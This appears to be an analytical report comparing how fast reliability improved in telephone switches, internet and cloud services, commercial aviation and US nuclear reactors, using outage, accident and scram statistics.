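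Software was a larger expense. Maintenance routines made up more than half of the 5ESS program, and Kuhn estimates that about half of the software in telephone switches detects and corrects errors. The companies also paid people to watch the switches around the clock, and manufacturers kept specialists on call who could correct a switch's software from thousands of miles away. Kuhn gives these people much of the credit for the network's reliability. They ended many failures in under an hour, often just by restarting the switch.

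The companies chose to accept some downtime from overloads. Kuhn thinks larger networks could have prevented most of it, but at a price customers would not have found worth paying. By his figures, eliminating overloads completely would have added a quarter of a nine.

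## What availability do internet and cloud services reach, and why do they stop there?

Computers started out much less dependable than telephone switches. Jim Gray (1999) estimated in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, that computer availability rose from 90% in the 1950s to 99.99% for well-managed systems in 1999. Computers therefore added three nines in 45 years, or one every 15 years, about twice the pace of telephone switches between 1980 and the mid-1990s.

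The estimate is rough because it rests on two round numbers unsupported by data. If the true downtime at each end differed from Gray's figure by a factor of two, the pace could be from 12 to 19 years per nine. The choice of systems affects the estimate more. Gray estimated that web users experienced about 99% availability, and blamed fragile protocols and companies' hurry to get to market. From the computers of the 1950s to the web of 1999, availability improved by one nine in 45 years.

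Two years later, Gray (2001) wrote in *Functionality, Availability, Agility, Manageability, Scalability* that availability had declined. Telephones had delivered five nines and commercial computers four, but mobile calls now faded in and out, and people had come to expect two nines from websites. One internet company boasted in its quarterly report that it had finally reached 99%, which is about 100 minutes of downtime a week.

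Gray admitted he didn't know the reason, but his experience with TerraServer, a Microsoft website he helped run, offers a clue. Its database had five nines of availability over the previous year, even though one machine had serious hardware problems. The site's users got only about two nines, because of operators' mistakes and sabotage.

Gray's goal for future research was a system that is down for less than one second per century. He called this eight nines, but it is 9.5, since eight nines would allow 32 seconds of downtime per century. At 15 years per nine, getting there from 99.99% would take about 80 years. Companies that run internet services have mostly chosen to aim much lower.

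### Error budgets

A service level objective is a target for how well a service should work, for example that 99.9% of requests in a month should succeed. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) explains how Google uses such targets to decide when developers may change a service. The error budget is 100% minus the objective. While some of the month's budget remains, developers may launch new features. Once it runs out, they may release only urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the errors.

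With an objective of 99.9%, the budget is 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month, or 43.2 minutes, as Google's *Availability Table* shows. Suppose a faulty release takes the whole service down for 20 minutes, leaving 23.2 minutes. A second release makes a tenth of all requests fail for two hours. If traffic is steady, that is equivalent to 12 minutes of complete outage and leaves 11.2 minutes. A third release takes the service down for 15 minutes, which exceeds the remaining budget, so releases stop until the next month begins. Many Google services use a sliding window instead, so the 20 minutes used by the first outage return to the budget 30 days after it.

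Google treats an availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because a team that does much better than its target has given up features it could have launched. A 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. If each release causes four minutes of downtime on average, the team can make about ten releases a month. If engineers then halve the downtime per release, the team can make about twenty releases a month instead of raising availability above 99.9%.

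### Why not aim higher?

Google stops adding nines partly because users wouldn't notice the improvement. The company measured how many requests fail because of users' internet providers, and found that it was typically between 0.01% and 1%. For a user whose provider loses 0.1% of requests, improving a service from 99.9% to 99.99% cuts total failures from about 0.2% to 0.11%, a gain of a quarter of a nine. Improving it again to 99.999% cuts them only to 0.101%, a gain of 0.04 nines. Treynor and colleagues make exceptions for products such as pacemakers and antilock brakes, which have no internet connection to hide their failures from the user.

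The other reason is cost. Google warns that an improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before, including spare equipment and the time of engineers who could have been building features. Google gives no figures to support the factor of 100.

The benefit also shrinks with each nine. In Google's example, a service with revenue of $1 million improves its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. If every request is worth the same, the improvement is worth $900. By the same arithmetic, going on to 99.999% would be worth another $90. The first improvement would be worth buying at $500, but the second would not be worth buying at 100 times that price, or $50,000.

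The calculation leaves out customers who go elsewhere or try again later. The result also depends heavily on the size of the business. With $100 billion in revenue, the same two nines would be worth $90 million and $9 million. Companies can therefore justify more nines for large services than for small ones, and Google's targets fit this pattern. In 2017 it aimed for 99.99% for most of its services and, internally, 99.999% for some, notably global cloud services that many other businesses rely on. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business software, because YouTube was growing quickly and new features mattered more.

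### Dependencies

A service can't be more available than the things it needs to work. If it stops whenever its database stops, its downtime includes all of the database's. If it has several such dependencies and they fail at different times, their downtimes add up.

Treynor and colleagues give the example of a service with a target of 99.99%, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. It has five critical dependencies, each with 99.999% availability. Together they can cause 26 minutes of downtime, which leaves 27 for the service's own faults. The service runs in five separate sections, and its engineers expect one complete outage a year and three that each affect one section. These are equivalent to 1.6 complete outages, so each outage can last about 17 minutes. Monitoring takes two minutes to raise the alarm and the engineer on call takes five to start work, so ten minutes remain to fix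 the problem.

If the five dependencies were each only 99.99% available, they would together use up 263 minutes of downtime a year, five times the whole budget. Google's rule of thumb is therefore that a critical dependency needs one more nine than the service that relies on it. If a service and its database both depend on the same network, the network's downtime counts only once, so a further nine isn't needed at every level down.

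Many services can't apply the rule exactly because they don't know how reliable their dependencies are. Amazon Web Services' *Availability with dependencies* gives the example of internet routing, which often comes with no promised availability. It treats a calculated maximum availability as accurate only to an order of magnitude, and recommends having fewer dependencies.

Engineers can also make a dependency less critical. Gray described online shops that keep their own copy of the data needed to take an order, and pass the order to less reliable systems later. He thought this could raise the availability customers perceive from three nines to four. The less reliable systems fail as often as before, but customers can still place orders during those failures.

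### Promises and outages

Google's internal targets are stricter than its contracts partly because users become unhappy well before a service breaches its contract. An availability guarantee also covers only the conditions it names. In 2002 several computer makers were advertising five nines, but Hewlett-Packard's guarantee applied only "in certain pre-defined, pre-tested customer environments", according to *ACME*, a set of USENIX conference slides. That excludes many of the operator mistakes that reduced availability for TerraServer's users.

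Three large outages in the autumn of 2025 show how far a single fault can pull measured availability below such figures. The last column gives the availability over a year for a customer whose service was down for the whole outage and at no other time.

| Outage | What set it off | Duration | Best possible year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's DynamoDB database service in northern Virginia, October 19–20 | Two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other | 2 h 52 min | 99.97% |
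| Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which delivers web traffic, October 29–30 | An invalid configuration change | 8 h 20 min | 99.90% |
| Cloudflare, whose network protects and delivers other companies' websites, November 18 | A change to database permissions | 3 h 10 min | 99.96% |

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the first outage to the program that kept DynamoDB's internet addresses up to date. Three copies of the program ran independently so that the others could carry on if one failed. One copy, which had fallen far behind, overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one just as another copy was deleting old lists. The deletion removed every address for the service in that region and left the program unable to repair the damage, so engineers had to fix the problem manually.

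Problems continued for almost 12 hours after the fault was fixed. AWS's system for starting rented computers no longer had a valid record of which physical servers it could use. When DynamoDB came back, the system began re-registering them all, but this took so long that registrations expired before it could finish. Engineers had no established procedure for this. The failure affected 142 AWS services, according to PPC Land (2025). Telephone switches had the same weakness, since failed recovery was their largest source of processor downtime.

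At Cloudflare, the permissions change caused a database query to return duplicate rows, which went into a file that helps the network recognize automated traffic. The duplicates pushed the file from its usual 60 or so features of web requests past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. Cloudflare (2025) reports that good and bad versions of the file alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing, and engineers suspected an attack. The company later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but by the times in its first report, about three hours passed before most traffic flowed normally.

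On December 5, Cloudflare failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications behind its network. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies sending configuration changes everywhere at once as a cause of both outages. These changes reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds, whereas it released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, and could withdraw it automatically if errors rose. By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished the work that it believes would have prevented both outages, including a system that releases configuration changes gradually.

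A configuration change also caused Azure Front Door's problem, according to Microsoft's review, quoted in InfoQ (2025). ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, notes that the service had already had another configuration incident that month.

Releasing updates in stages doesn't always prevent widespread failures. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident that began on September 30, 2026, and affected more than 30 regions over nearly six hours. Microsoft normally updates the gateways that link customers' networks to its cloud in stages, but it had paused some updates. When the pause expired, many resumed at once and overloaded the system that supplies the gateways' settings. Some gateways reported as healthy before they had their settings back, so the update moved on to their backups, and customers temporarily lost both.

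### AI services

AI model services have outages of the same kind. On September 29, 2026, customers of Azure's OpenAI service in central Sweden had intermittent failures for five hours and 55 minutes. Microsoft had deployed an update at the busiest time of day, and the update cleared stored copies of account information. Requests to the system holding the originals rose to about 20 times their normal level. Its servers ran out of network connections and failed an automatic health check, which repeatedly restarted them. Engineers tried adding capacity for hours, but service recovered only after they changed the health check.

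If every request had failed during those hours, availability in that region would have been at most 99.2% for September. The actual upper limit was higher, because the failures were intermittent and customers on some plans could have their requests sent to other regions. Microsoft's review doesn't include the share of requests that failed, so we can't calculate the service's uptime from it. Uptime also counts a wrong answer delivered on time as a success, so an agent could fail most of its tasks on a service with four nines.

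### More nines, or more change?

The best-run services have probably gained less availability since 1999 than Gray's pace would imply, and perhaps none. At that pace, well-managed systems would have gained another 1.8 nines by 2026 and would be down for less than a minute a year, but the outages of 2025 lasted hours. Google's usual target in 2017 was 99.99%, the same level that Gray gave for well-managed systems 18 years earlier. Its strictest cloud services aimed for 99.999%, though that target doesn't show what they achieved.

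Ordinary websites have probably improved more. A site that was down for the full eight hours and 20 minutes of the Azure Front Door outage could still have had 99.9% availability for the year if nothing else went wrong, with a tenth of the downtime that Gray's web users experienced. But sites that share a provider now go down together when it fails.

Scale and the rate of change have grown. In 2001 Gray was impressed that Google ran 8,000 computers with a staff of 12. Cloudflare now has data centers in hundreds of cities and updates its software several times a day. If the number of changes rises tenfold while the chance that a change causes an outage falls tenfold, availability stays the same, even though engineers have added a nine of reliability per change. Error budgets encourage teams to use reliability gains this way, to make more changes. Measuring the gain that availability figures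 hide would require a long record of failures per change.

Services can't simply recover that gain by changing less. Cloudflare's December outage began while the company was trying to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Waiting would have avoided the outage but left those customers exposed to attack.

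## How quickly did flying become safer?

Aviation, unlike internet services, has a record of failures per use that covers more than 60 years. Most of it comes from two series. Boeing counts fatal accidents per million departures of large commercial jets, leaving out Soviet- and Chinese-built aircraft because it lacks data on their flights. Barnett and Reig Torra count deaths per passenger boarding on commercial flights of all kinds, and include deliberate attacks, which Boeing excludes.

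Boeing's rate fell from above 35 per million departures in 1959 to below 5 by 1969, according to Werfelman in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents for 2016–2025. Its regional figures imply about 285 million departures, or about 0.11 fatal accidents per million. The figures for deaths per boarding come from MIT News.

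| Measure | Period | Change | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 1959 to 1969 | Over 35 to under 5 | About 12 |
| | 1969 to 2016–2025 | Under 5 to 0.11 | About 31 |
| Deaths per boarding | 1968–1977 to 1978–1987 | 1 in 350,000 to 1 in 750,000 | 30 |
| | 1978–1987 to 1988–1997 | To 1 in 1.3 million | 42 |
| | 1988–1997 to 1998–2007 | To 1 in 2.7 million | 32 |
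| | 1998–2007 to 2008–2017 | To 1 in 7.9 million | 21 |
| | 2008–2017 to 2018–2022 | To 1 in 13.7 million | 31 |

Jets gained most of a nine in their first decade, and each nine since then has taken about 30 years. Bell's electronic exchanges also improved fastest when they were new. The accident rate for 1959, when jets were new, is uncertain because it must be based on few accidents. Even in 1965, jets made only 1.8 million flights, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026). If the true 1959 rate was half the reported one, the first decade's pace was about 18 years per nine, still much faster than any sustained since.

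### Has the pace been steady?

Deaths in air travel vary so much from year to year that a single year's count is a poor guide to the trend. Twelve people died in 2017 and 473 in 2018, according to an MIT News article on an earlier paper by Barnett.

Five-year averages are more useful than single-year figures. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, calculates a "fatality risk" that counts each accident as the share of people aboard who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) reports that the average fell from 0.21 per million flights in the five years to 2016 to 0.12 in the five years to 2019. It was still 0.12 in the five years to 2025, but would have reached 0.08 if it had kept halving every decade after 2019.

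That looks like a plateau, but there were too few crashes to be sure. At 0.12 per million flights, the 172 million flights of 2021–2025 had the equivalent of about 21 crashes with no survivors, and at 0.08 they would have had 14. Chance typically moves a count of 21 by four or five, and the 2019 average is about as uncertain. People have declared a plateau too early before. According to an older commentary in FlightGlobal, improvement had stopped in 2003, but deaths per boarding fell by two-thirds between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, the largest drop in the series.

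Boeing's count, which leaves out propeller aircraft, looks better: the fatal accident rate fell 60% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, or 25 years per nine. Werfelman cites a similar drop of 65% from the previous edition of Boeing's report, but gives the period as 1975 to 2024, which would mean more than a century per nine. This is almost certainly a misreading of a comparison between the last two decades, because the rise in departures given in the same sentence is only 23%, whereas Airbus shows yearly flights roughly quadrupling since 1975.

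### The accidents of 2025 and 2026

Whether 2025 was safer than 2024 depends on who is counting.

| Source | What it covers | Fatal accidents, 2024 | Fatal accidents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Mostly Western-built jets with over 40 seats | 4 | 3 |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights, airplanes over 5.7 tonnes | 10 | 4 |
| IATA | Commercial flights, jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | 7 | 8 |

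ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures in one year, a gain of 0.4 of a nine. IATA reports that the rate rose slightly. Both report more deaths. ICAO counts 387 in 2025, or 78 per billion passengers, about one death per 13 million passengers. That is about the same as Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018–2022, although ICAO also counts people killed on the ground.

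One crash accounts for most of the total. On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed soon after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people aboard and 19 on the ground. Without it, ICAO's figure would have been about one death in 39 million passengers, half a nine better. Boeing and Airbus leave the crash out of their statistics until investigators determine its cause, so Boeing's table shows 67 deaths aboard for 2025, compared with 394 in IATA (2026).

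The year 2026 had been less deadly for airlines as of early December. On March 22, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck, killing both pilots, according to Flight Safety Australia. ICAO had recorded no accident of that kind in 2025 and suggested that investments in runway safety were working, though one year is weak evidence for that. Two cargo jets also had fatal accidents, one off Pakistan in July and one at Miami in September, each killing five people. Three fatal jet accidents in a year would again be about 0.09 per million flights. The deadliest airline crash seems to have been that of a small propeller aircraft in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed 17 people.

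### What made flying safer?

Fixing the cause of each accident probably explains only part of the improvement. Judging from Airbus's yearly totals, jets had made about 20 million flights by 1969. By Boeing's count, the total had reached about 855 million by the middle of the 2016–2025 period. Cumulative flights therefore grew about 43-fold while the fatal accident rate fell about 46-fold. That gives a learning exponent of about 1, compared with NIST's range of 0.3 to 0.6 for programs that find and repair faults. New designs, equipment and training may account for the difference.

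Airlines adopted turbine engines, pressurized cabins and radar from the military after the Second World War. Engine failures now cause few deaths, and Boeing lists them as the main cause of two of the 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025. Airbus tracks later changes by sorting jets into four generations based on their cockpit technology.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
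|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 | 2025 |

The first and last rates are 1.8 nines apart, but they come from different decades, so the gap also reflects improvements in airports, training and air traffic control. Only the last two generations' rates come from the same decade, and they differ by half a nine. Even that comparison is not quite fair, because airlines often use older aircraft for cargo, as the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) notes, and the newest generation's rate is based on only about six accidents. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft make 79% of the newest generation's flights.

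The figures for particular kinds of accident are more persuasive, because they cover the accidents that the equipment is designed to prevent. The first ground-proximity warning systems, which US regulators required from the mid-1970s, measured the height above the ground by radio and sounded an alarm if it shrank too fast. Because they measured only the ground below, they could warn too late of a steep mountain ahead. Since the 1990s, newer systems have compared the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Airbus finds that crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer for third-generation aircraft than for second-generation aircraft, a gain of 0.9 of a nine.

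With fly-by-wire, the pilot's controls send signals to computers that move the wing and tail surfaces, and the computers can block commands that would make the aircraft stall. Fatal accidents from loss of control were 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third, enough to add one nine of reliability. Accidents in which the aircraft left the runway were 60% rarer. These figures are averages over each generation's whole life, so they too include some progress unrelated to the equipment.

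Collision warning systems on two aircraft exchange signals and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The United States required them on larger airliners by the end of 1993. Of the 31 fatal accidents Boeing lists for 2016–2025, one was a midair collision, between a regional jet and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025. However, in two of the 36 accidents Boeing lists for 2025, someone was seriously injured when an airliner maneuvered in response to a collision warning.

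Simulators let pilots practice engine failures and other emergencies without risking an aircraft. Since 1959, 42 jets have had fatal accidents on training, test, ferry and similar flights, but none did in 2016–2025. Simulators are probably a large part of the reason. But those 42 accidents are only 6.5% of all fatal jet accidents, and the effect of simulators on passenger flights is hard to separate from everything else that changed.

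Crew resource management trains captains to listen and junior pilots to speak up. Airbus says this training began in the 1970s and came into general use in the 1980s, but does not estimate how many accidents it prevented. Barnett lists training, collision warnings and the work of US regulators and accident investigators as likely causes of the long decline, but acknowledges that his work does not establish what caused it.

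Investigations spread the lesson of one crash to every airline that flies the same type of aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the airline. But IATA found that states had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations, and only 19% in Africa.

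In the late 1990s, US officials and companies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to base safety work on shared data instead of the latest crash. The team assigns each fatal accident to one main category, chooses measures against the categories that kill the most people, and checks whether those categories shrink. It aimed to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 80% in ten years and reported a cut of 83%, or a pace of 13 years per nine. Barnett's figures for domestic flights in developed countries show a similar fall of 81% between the 1990s and 2000–2006. Without a comparison group, no one can know how much of the improvement the team caused.

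### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators also set a target for the aircraft itself. A failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which US and European regulators interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. The number comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is one per billion hours.

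Nobody can confirm a rate this low by testing, as Butler and Finelli showed for flight software, so manufacturers use analysis to argue that their systems meet it. They list the ways each system can fail and how each failure would affect the aircraft. For each failure that could destroy the aircraft, they work out which combinations of smaller faults would cause it. They then use the failure rates of the parts, mostly from tests and service records, to calculate how often each combination should occur.

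Suppose two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, this should happen once in ten billion hours, ten times better than the target. But if 1% of failures disable both computers, it will happen about once in ten million hours, 100 times too often. Besides this calculation, the rules therefore require that no single failure can destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is, and that engineers look separately for shared causes. For software, the rules require more checks during development when an error would have more serious consequences, and don't assign a failure probability.

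Aircraft as a whole appear to have beaten the target. Boeing attributes five of the 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025 to failures of engines, other systems or components. Assuming the 2025 average of 2.4 hours per flight, that is about seven such accidents per billion flight hours, compared with the 100 that the original calculation allowed for all systems together.

This depends on classifying failures correctly, both before and after an accident. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed and killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing had rated such a failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly counteract it, so the one-in-a-billion requirement did not apply. Boeing's accident statistics count one of the crashes as a component failure. The other, in Indonesia, is evidently under another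 heading, because the statistics show no component failures for Asia and the Pacific.

### Differences between countries

Barnett's older series, which excludes terrorism and other crimes, gives the risk of death on a randomly chosen jet flight.

| Flights | 1960–1969 | 2000–2006 | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, developed countries | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 70 million | 21 |
| International, between developed countries | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 9 million | 28 |
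| Between developed and developing countries | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1.5 million | 44 |
| Within the developing world | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 30 |

Every group improved in every decade, but the gap between developing and developed countries widened. Flights within the developing world were ten times as dangerous as domestic flights in developed countries in the 1960s, and 35 times as dangerous by 2000–2006. Barnett and Reig Torra, who group countries by their safety records, found a similar gap in 2018–2022, when deaths per boarding in the riskiest group were 36.5 times those in the safest. At 30 years per nine, the riskiest group is 47 years behind the safest, which agrees with Barnett's remark that the riskier countries are now as safe as the safest were 40 to 50 years ago.

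Much of the recent gap comes from the type of aircraft airlines fly. For 2021–2025, IATA puts Africa's fatality risk at 1.83 per million flights, 15 times the world average. The risk was 4.12 on turboprops and zero on jets. But African jets made only about three million flights in those years, so their true risk could be as high as one per million. Their rate of all accidents, including nonfatal ones, was more than five times the world average for jets.

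### What would another nine cost?

The costs of successive safety measures are hard to separate, because many came with aircraft that airlines were buying anyway to save fuel or add routes. The measures also took time to spread. Fly-by-wire airliners entered service in 1988 but still made only 59% of jet flights in 2025. If they made every jet flight at their present accident rate, the overall rate would roughly halve, adding 0.3 of a nine.

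The value of a nine is easier to estimate. Suppose preventing one death is worth $10 million, the order of magnitude US regulators use. At the 1968–1977 level of risk, a tenfold cut was worth about $26 per boarding in today's money. At the 2018–2022 level, the next tenfold cut is worth about 66 cents per boarding, or about $3.3 billion a year with nearly 5 billion passengers.

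## Why did unplanned reactor shutdowns fall after Three Mile Island, and why did the fall stop?

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show a trend as airline crashes do, so the nuclear industry counts a much more common event, the unplanned shutdown. In March 1979, part of the core melted in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, in the worst accident in US commercial nuclear power. By about 2000, the rate of unplanned shutdowns at American reactors had fallen more than sevenfold. The fall then slowed sharply but didn't quite stop, and the rate took another 23 years to halve.

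### What a scram measures

A scram, or trip, is the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, according to *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) page. The rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. Instruments can trigger a scram automatically, or an operator can trigger one by hand.

Each scram requires the safety systems to work, and they nearly always do. The fuel keeps giving off heat after a scram, but the core is damaged only if several more things go wrong. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) gives three reasons why fewer scrams are still better. A scram at high power puts extreme mechanical and thermal loads on equipment, which may cause further failures. Every scram is also another chance for the safety systems to fail, and operators who see many scrams may stop following emergency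 procedures carefully.

Scrams are usually counted per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly what a typical reactor runs in a year, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). Counting per calendar year would make a reactor that stood idle for months look more reliable than it is, since it can't scram while it is off.

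### The record since 1976

No single series covers the whole period, but three together nearly do. David and colleagues recorded 5,349 operating runs at 47 older reactors. For later years, the rates below are the Nuclear Energy Institute's yearly totals divided by the operating time in Johnson and Ma (2023), *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*. The last row is based on counts from NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a log compiled from NRC notices, and on the assumption that reactors ran for as many hours a year as in 2022.

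| Period | Reactors | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Years per nine since the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 47 older ones | 5.7 | |
| 1980–1985 | 47 older ones | 4.5 | 46 |
| 1986–1991 | 47 older ones | 2.1 | 18 |
| 1988–1992 | All | 2.3 | |
| 1993–1997 | All | 1.3 | 20 |
| 1998–2002 | All | 0.76 | 21 |
| 2003–2007 | All | 0.68 | About 100 |
| 2008–2012 | All | 0.59 | About 80 |
| 2013–2017 | All | 0.49 | About 60 |
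| 2021–2025 | All | 0.38 | About 70 |

The industry claimed a slightly larger improvement. *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (Schuler and Burkhart, 1996) relayed its figure that automatic scrams fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, which is nearly one nine in 15 years. This is about right. By the industry's count, automatic scrams per reactor fell 3.5-fold from 1980 to 1988, and all scrams per operating hour fell another 2.1-fold by 1995. Together, these make a fall of 87%, or one nine in 17 years.

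The decline slowed after about 1997, when the yearly total dropped from 138 to 90. Johnson and Ma's figures show the same slowdown in the largest group of trips, those that don't directly impair the plant's ability to cool the reactor. These fell from 3.1 per reactor-year of operation in 1988 to 0.9 in 1997, then only to 0.4 by 2022. The time needed to add a nine rose from 17 years to 69. Even so, in pressurized-water reactors, about two-thirds of the fleet, the decline over 2013–2022 was too steady to attribute to chance.

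The current slowdown could end, as an earlier one did. In mid-1989, the NRC's *Performance Indicator Trends* noted that six of seven safety indicators had leveled off or risen slightly. Automatic scrams were the exception, and total scrams fell by almost two-thirds over the next eight years. By November 10, 2026, NukeWorker had logged 19 scrams for the year, compared with about 35 expected by that date from the recent average. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, but this is only one year of data.

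### What brought the rate down

In 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and advise its own members. By the end of 1980 every US company running or building a nuclear plant had joined, and by 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees. It sent teams to evaluate plants, accredited training programs, passed reports of each plant's problems to the others, and helped plants deal with equipment that kept failing.

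Sharing reports mattered because no plant had enough failures of its own to learn from quickly. A reactor in 1980 typically had about seven automatic scrams a year, while the whole fleet had about 530 in 1985, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. Bell's engineers could likewise learn from failures across their thousand telephone exchanges.

INPO also pressured managers by comparing their plants. *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989) includes INPO's history of its performance indicator program. At INPO's first workshop for chief executives, in 1980, an adviser told them they needed a quantitative measure of each utility's progress. In 1985 INPO settled on a common set of indicators and asked every utility to set goals for 1990. INPO published industry averages, not a ranking, and discussed individual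 results mainly with senior executives, who could see how their plants compared.

INPO had plants look for single-point vulnerabilities, meaning parts whose failure alone would trip the reactor. Plants could then replace, duplicate or better maintain those parts. Training capacity grew faster than the fleet. Utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, while the number of training staff rose eightfold. The NRC stationed at least two resident inspectors at each site and required plants to report serious events immediately.

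Longer runs between refuelings probably also helped. David and colleagues note that the risk of an unplanned outage is high in the first days after a restart, falls quickly, and rises again late in a long run, so each avoided outage also avoids a risky restart. In their sample, the average run rose from 26 days in 1976–1979 to 53 days in 1986–1991.

After adjusting for the timing of runs, David and colleagues found that the risk of an unplanned outage was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and about 50% lower in 1986–1991 than in the years before the accident. Most of the improvement therefore came more than five years after the NRC's main reforms began. That timing fits INPO's 1985 goals better, though training and new equipment take years to have an effect.

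The gains came mostly at the plants with the worst records, as one would expect if comparisons with other plants embarrassed their managers. Some of this may be chance, because plants that were merely unlucky in the late 1970s would have improved anyway. Every utility joined INPO and came under the same regulator, so there is no comparison group to show what INPO or the regulator achieved alone.

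### Why progress slowed

One reason the fall slowed is that the fleet stopped growing. Reactors ran for a combined 76 years in 1988, 96 in 2007 and 86 in 2022, so each year added a smaller percentage to their total experience. If the fleet had accumulated 500 to 1,200 reactor-years before 1988, its experience grew about half as fast in percentage terms after 2000 as in the 1990s. If each doubling of experience had kept cutting the shutdown rate by the same percentage, the time needed to add a nine would have roughly doubled. It nearly quadrupled, from about 20 years to 75, so something else must have changed too.

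The fall may have stopped partly because plants had met their targets. The median reactor had no automatic scrams in 1998, 1999 or 2000, and by 2000 the industry had met all ten of the goals it had set. The NRC then set new thresholds, based on performance in 1997–1998, that about 95% of plants already met. Plants got no easier treatment for going further below a threshold. The NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in the top category in its assessments for 2025.

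The NRC also closed its program for tracking industry trends in 2016 because the program had never led to any regulatory action, according to the agency's *Industry Trends*.

### Could the count mislead?

An operator who sees trouble coming can shut the reactor down by hand before the automatic system acts. Because INPO left manual scrams out of its published figures, those figures would then improve even if the plant had as much trouble as before.

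This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. At the 47 older reactors, unplanned outages that began without a scram also fell, from 2.8 per year of operation in 1976–1979 to 1.6 in 1986–1991. For later years, subtracting the automatic scrams in the NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* from the industry's totals gives a rough count of manual scrams.

| Period | Automatic scrams a year | Manual scrams a year |
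|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 60 | 34 |
| 2006–2008 | 38 | 32 |
| 2011–2026 | 29 | 20 |

Automatic scrams fell at first while manual scrams held steady, and later both declined. Counting only automatic scrams therefore overstated progress in the early 2000s, but operators were not just replacing automatic scrams with manual ones.

More worryingly, pressure to reduce scrams could stop an operator from starting one that is needed. INPO left manual scrams out of its count for this reason. In September 1989 its president, Zack Pate, complained to the NRC that 37 of 61 recent plant assessments discussed automatic scrams, often urging the plant to have fewer. He compared this to aviation regulators pressing pilots not to cancel flights. At one plant, he wrote, pressure to shorten the list of pending repairs had made staff reluctant to report defects.

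Pate also mentioned several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to scram a reactor, but conceded that nobody could directly blame the NRC for them. Taylor, then acting head of the NRC staff, replied that the examples did not show widespread misuse, though he promised clearer guidance. The worry is reasonable, but we can't test it with the scram count, because the count also falls when an operator wrongly avoids a scram.

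A low count of unplanned shutdowns also doesn't show that a plant is safe. Of the 47 reactors, Unit 1 at Three Mile Island had the lowest estimated risk of unplanned outages in 1976–1979, and the reactor that melted was Unit 2 at the same plant.

### Did accidents become less likely?

Other warning signs fell along with scrams. According to the NRC's fact sheet, plants activated their safety systems about a tenth as often in 2007 as in 1985. Events that the NRC judged significant, such as degraded safety equipment or a shutdown with complications, dropped from almost 2.5 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 or less.

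The NRC also looks for accident precursors, which are events that noticeably raise the chance of core damage, or equipment faults that raise it by at least one in a million. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors in 2015–2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the program began. But there was no significant trend within the decade, and two events accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

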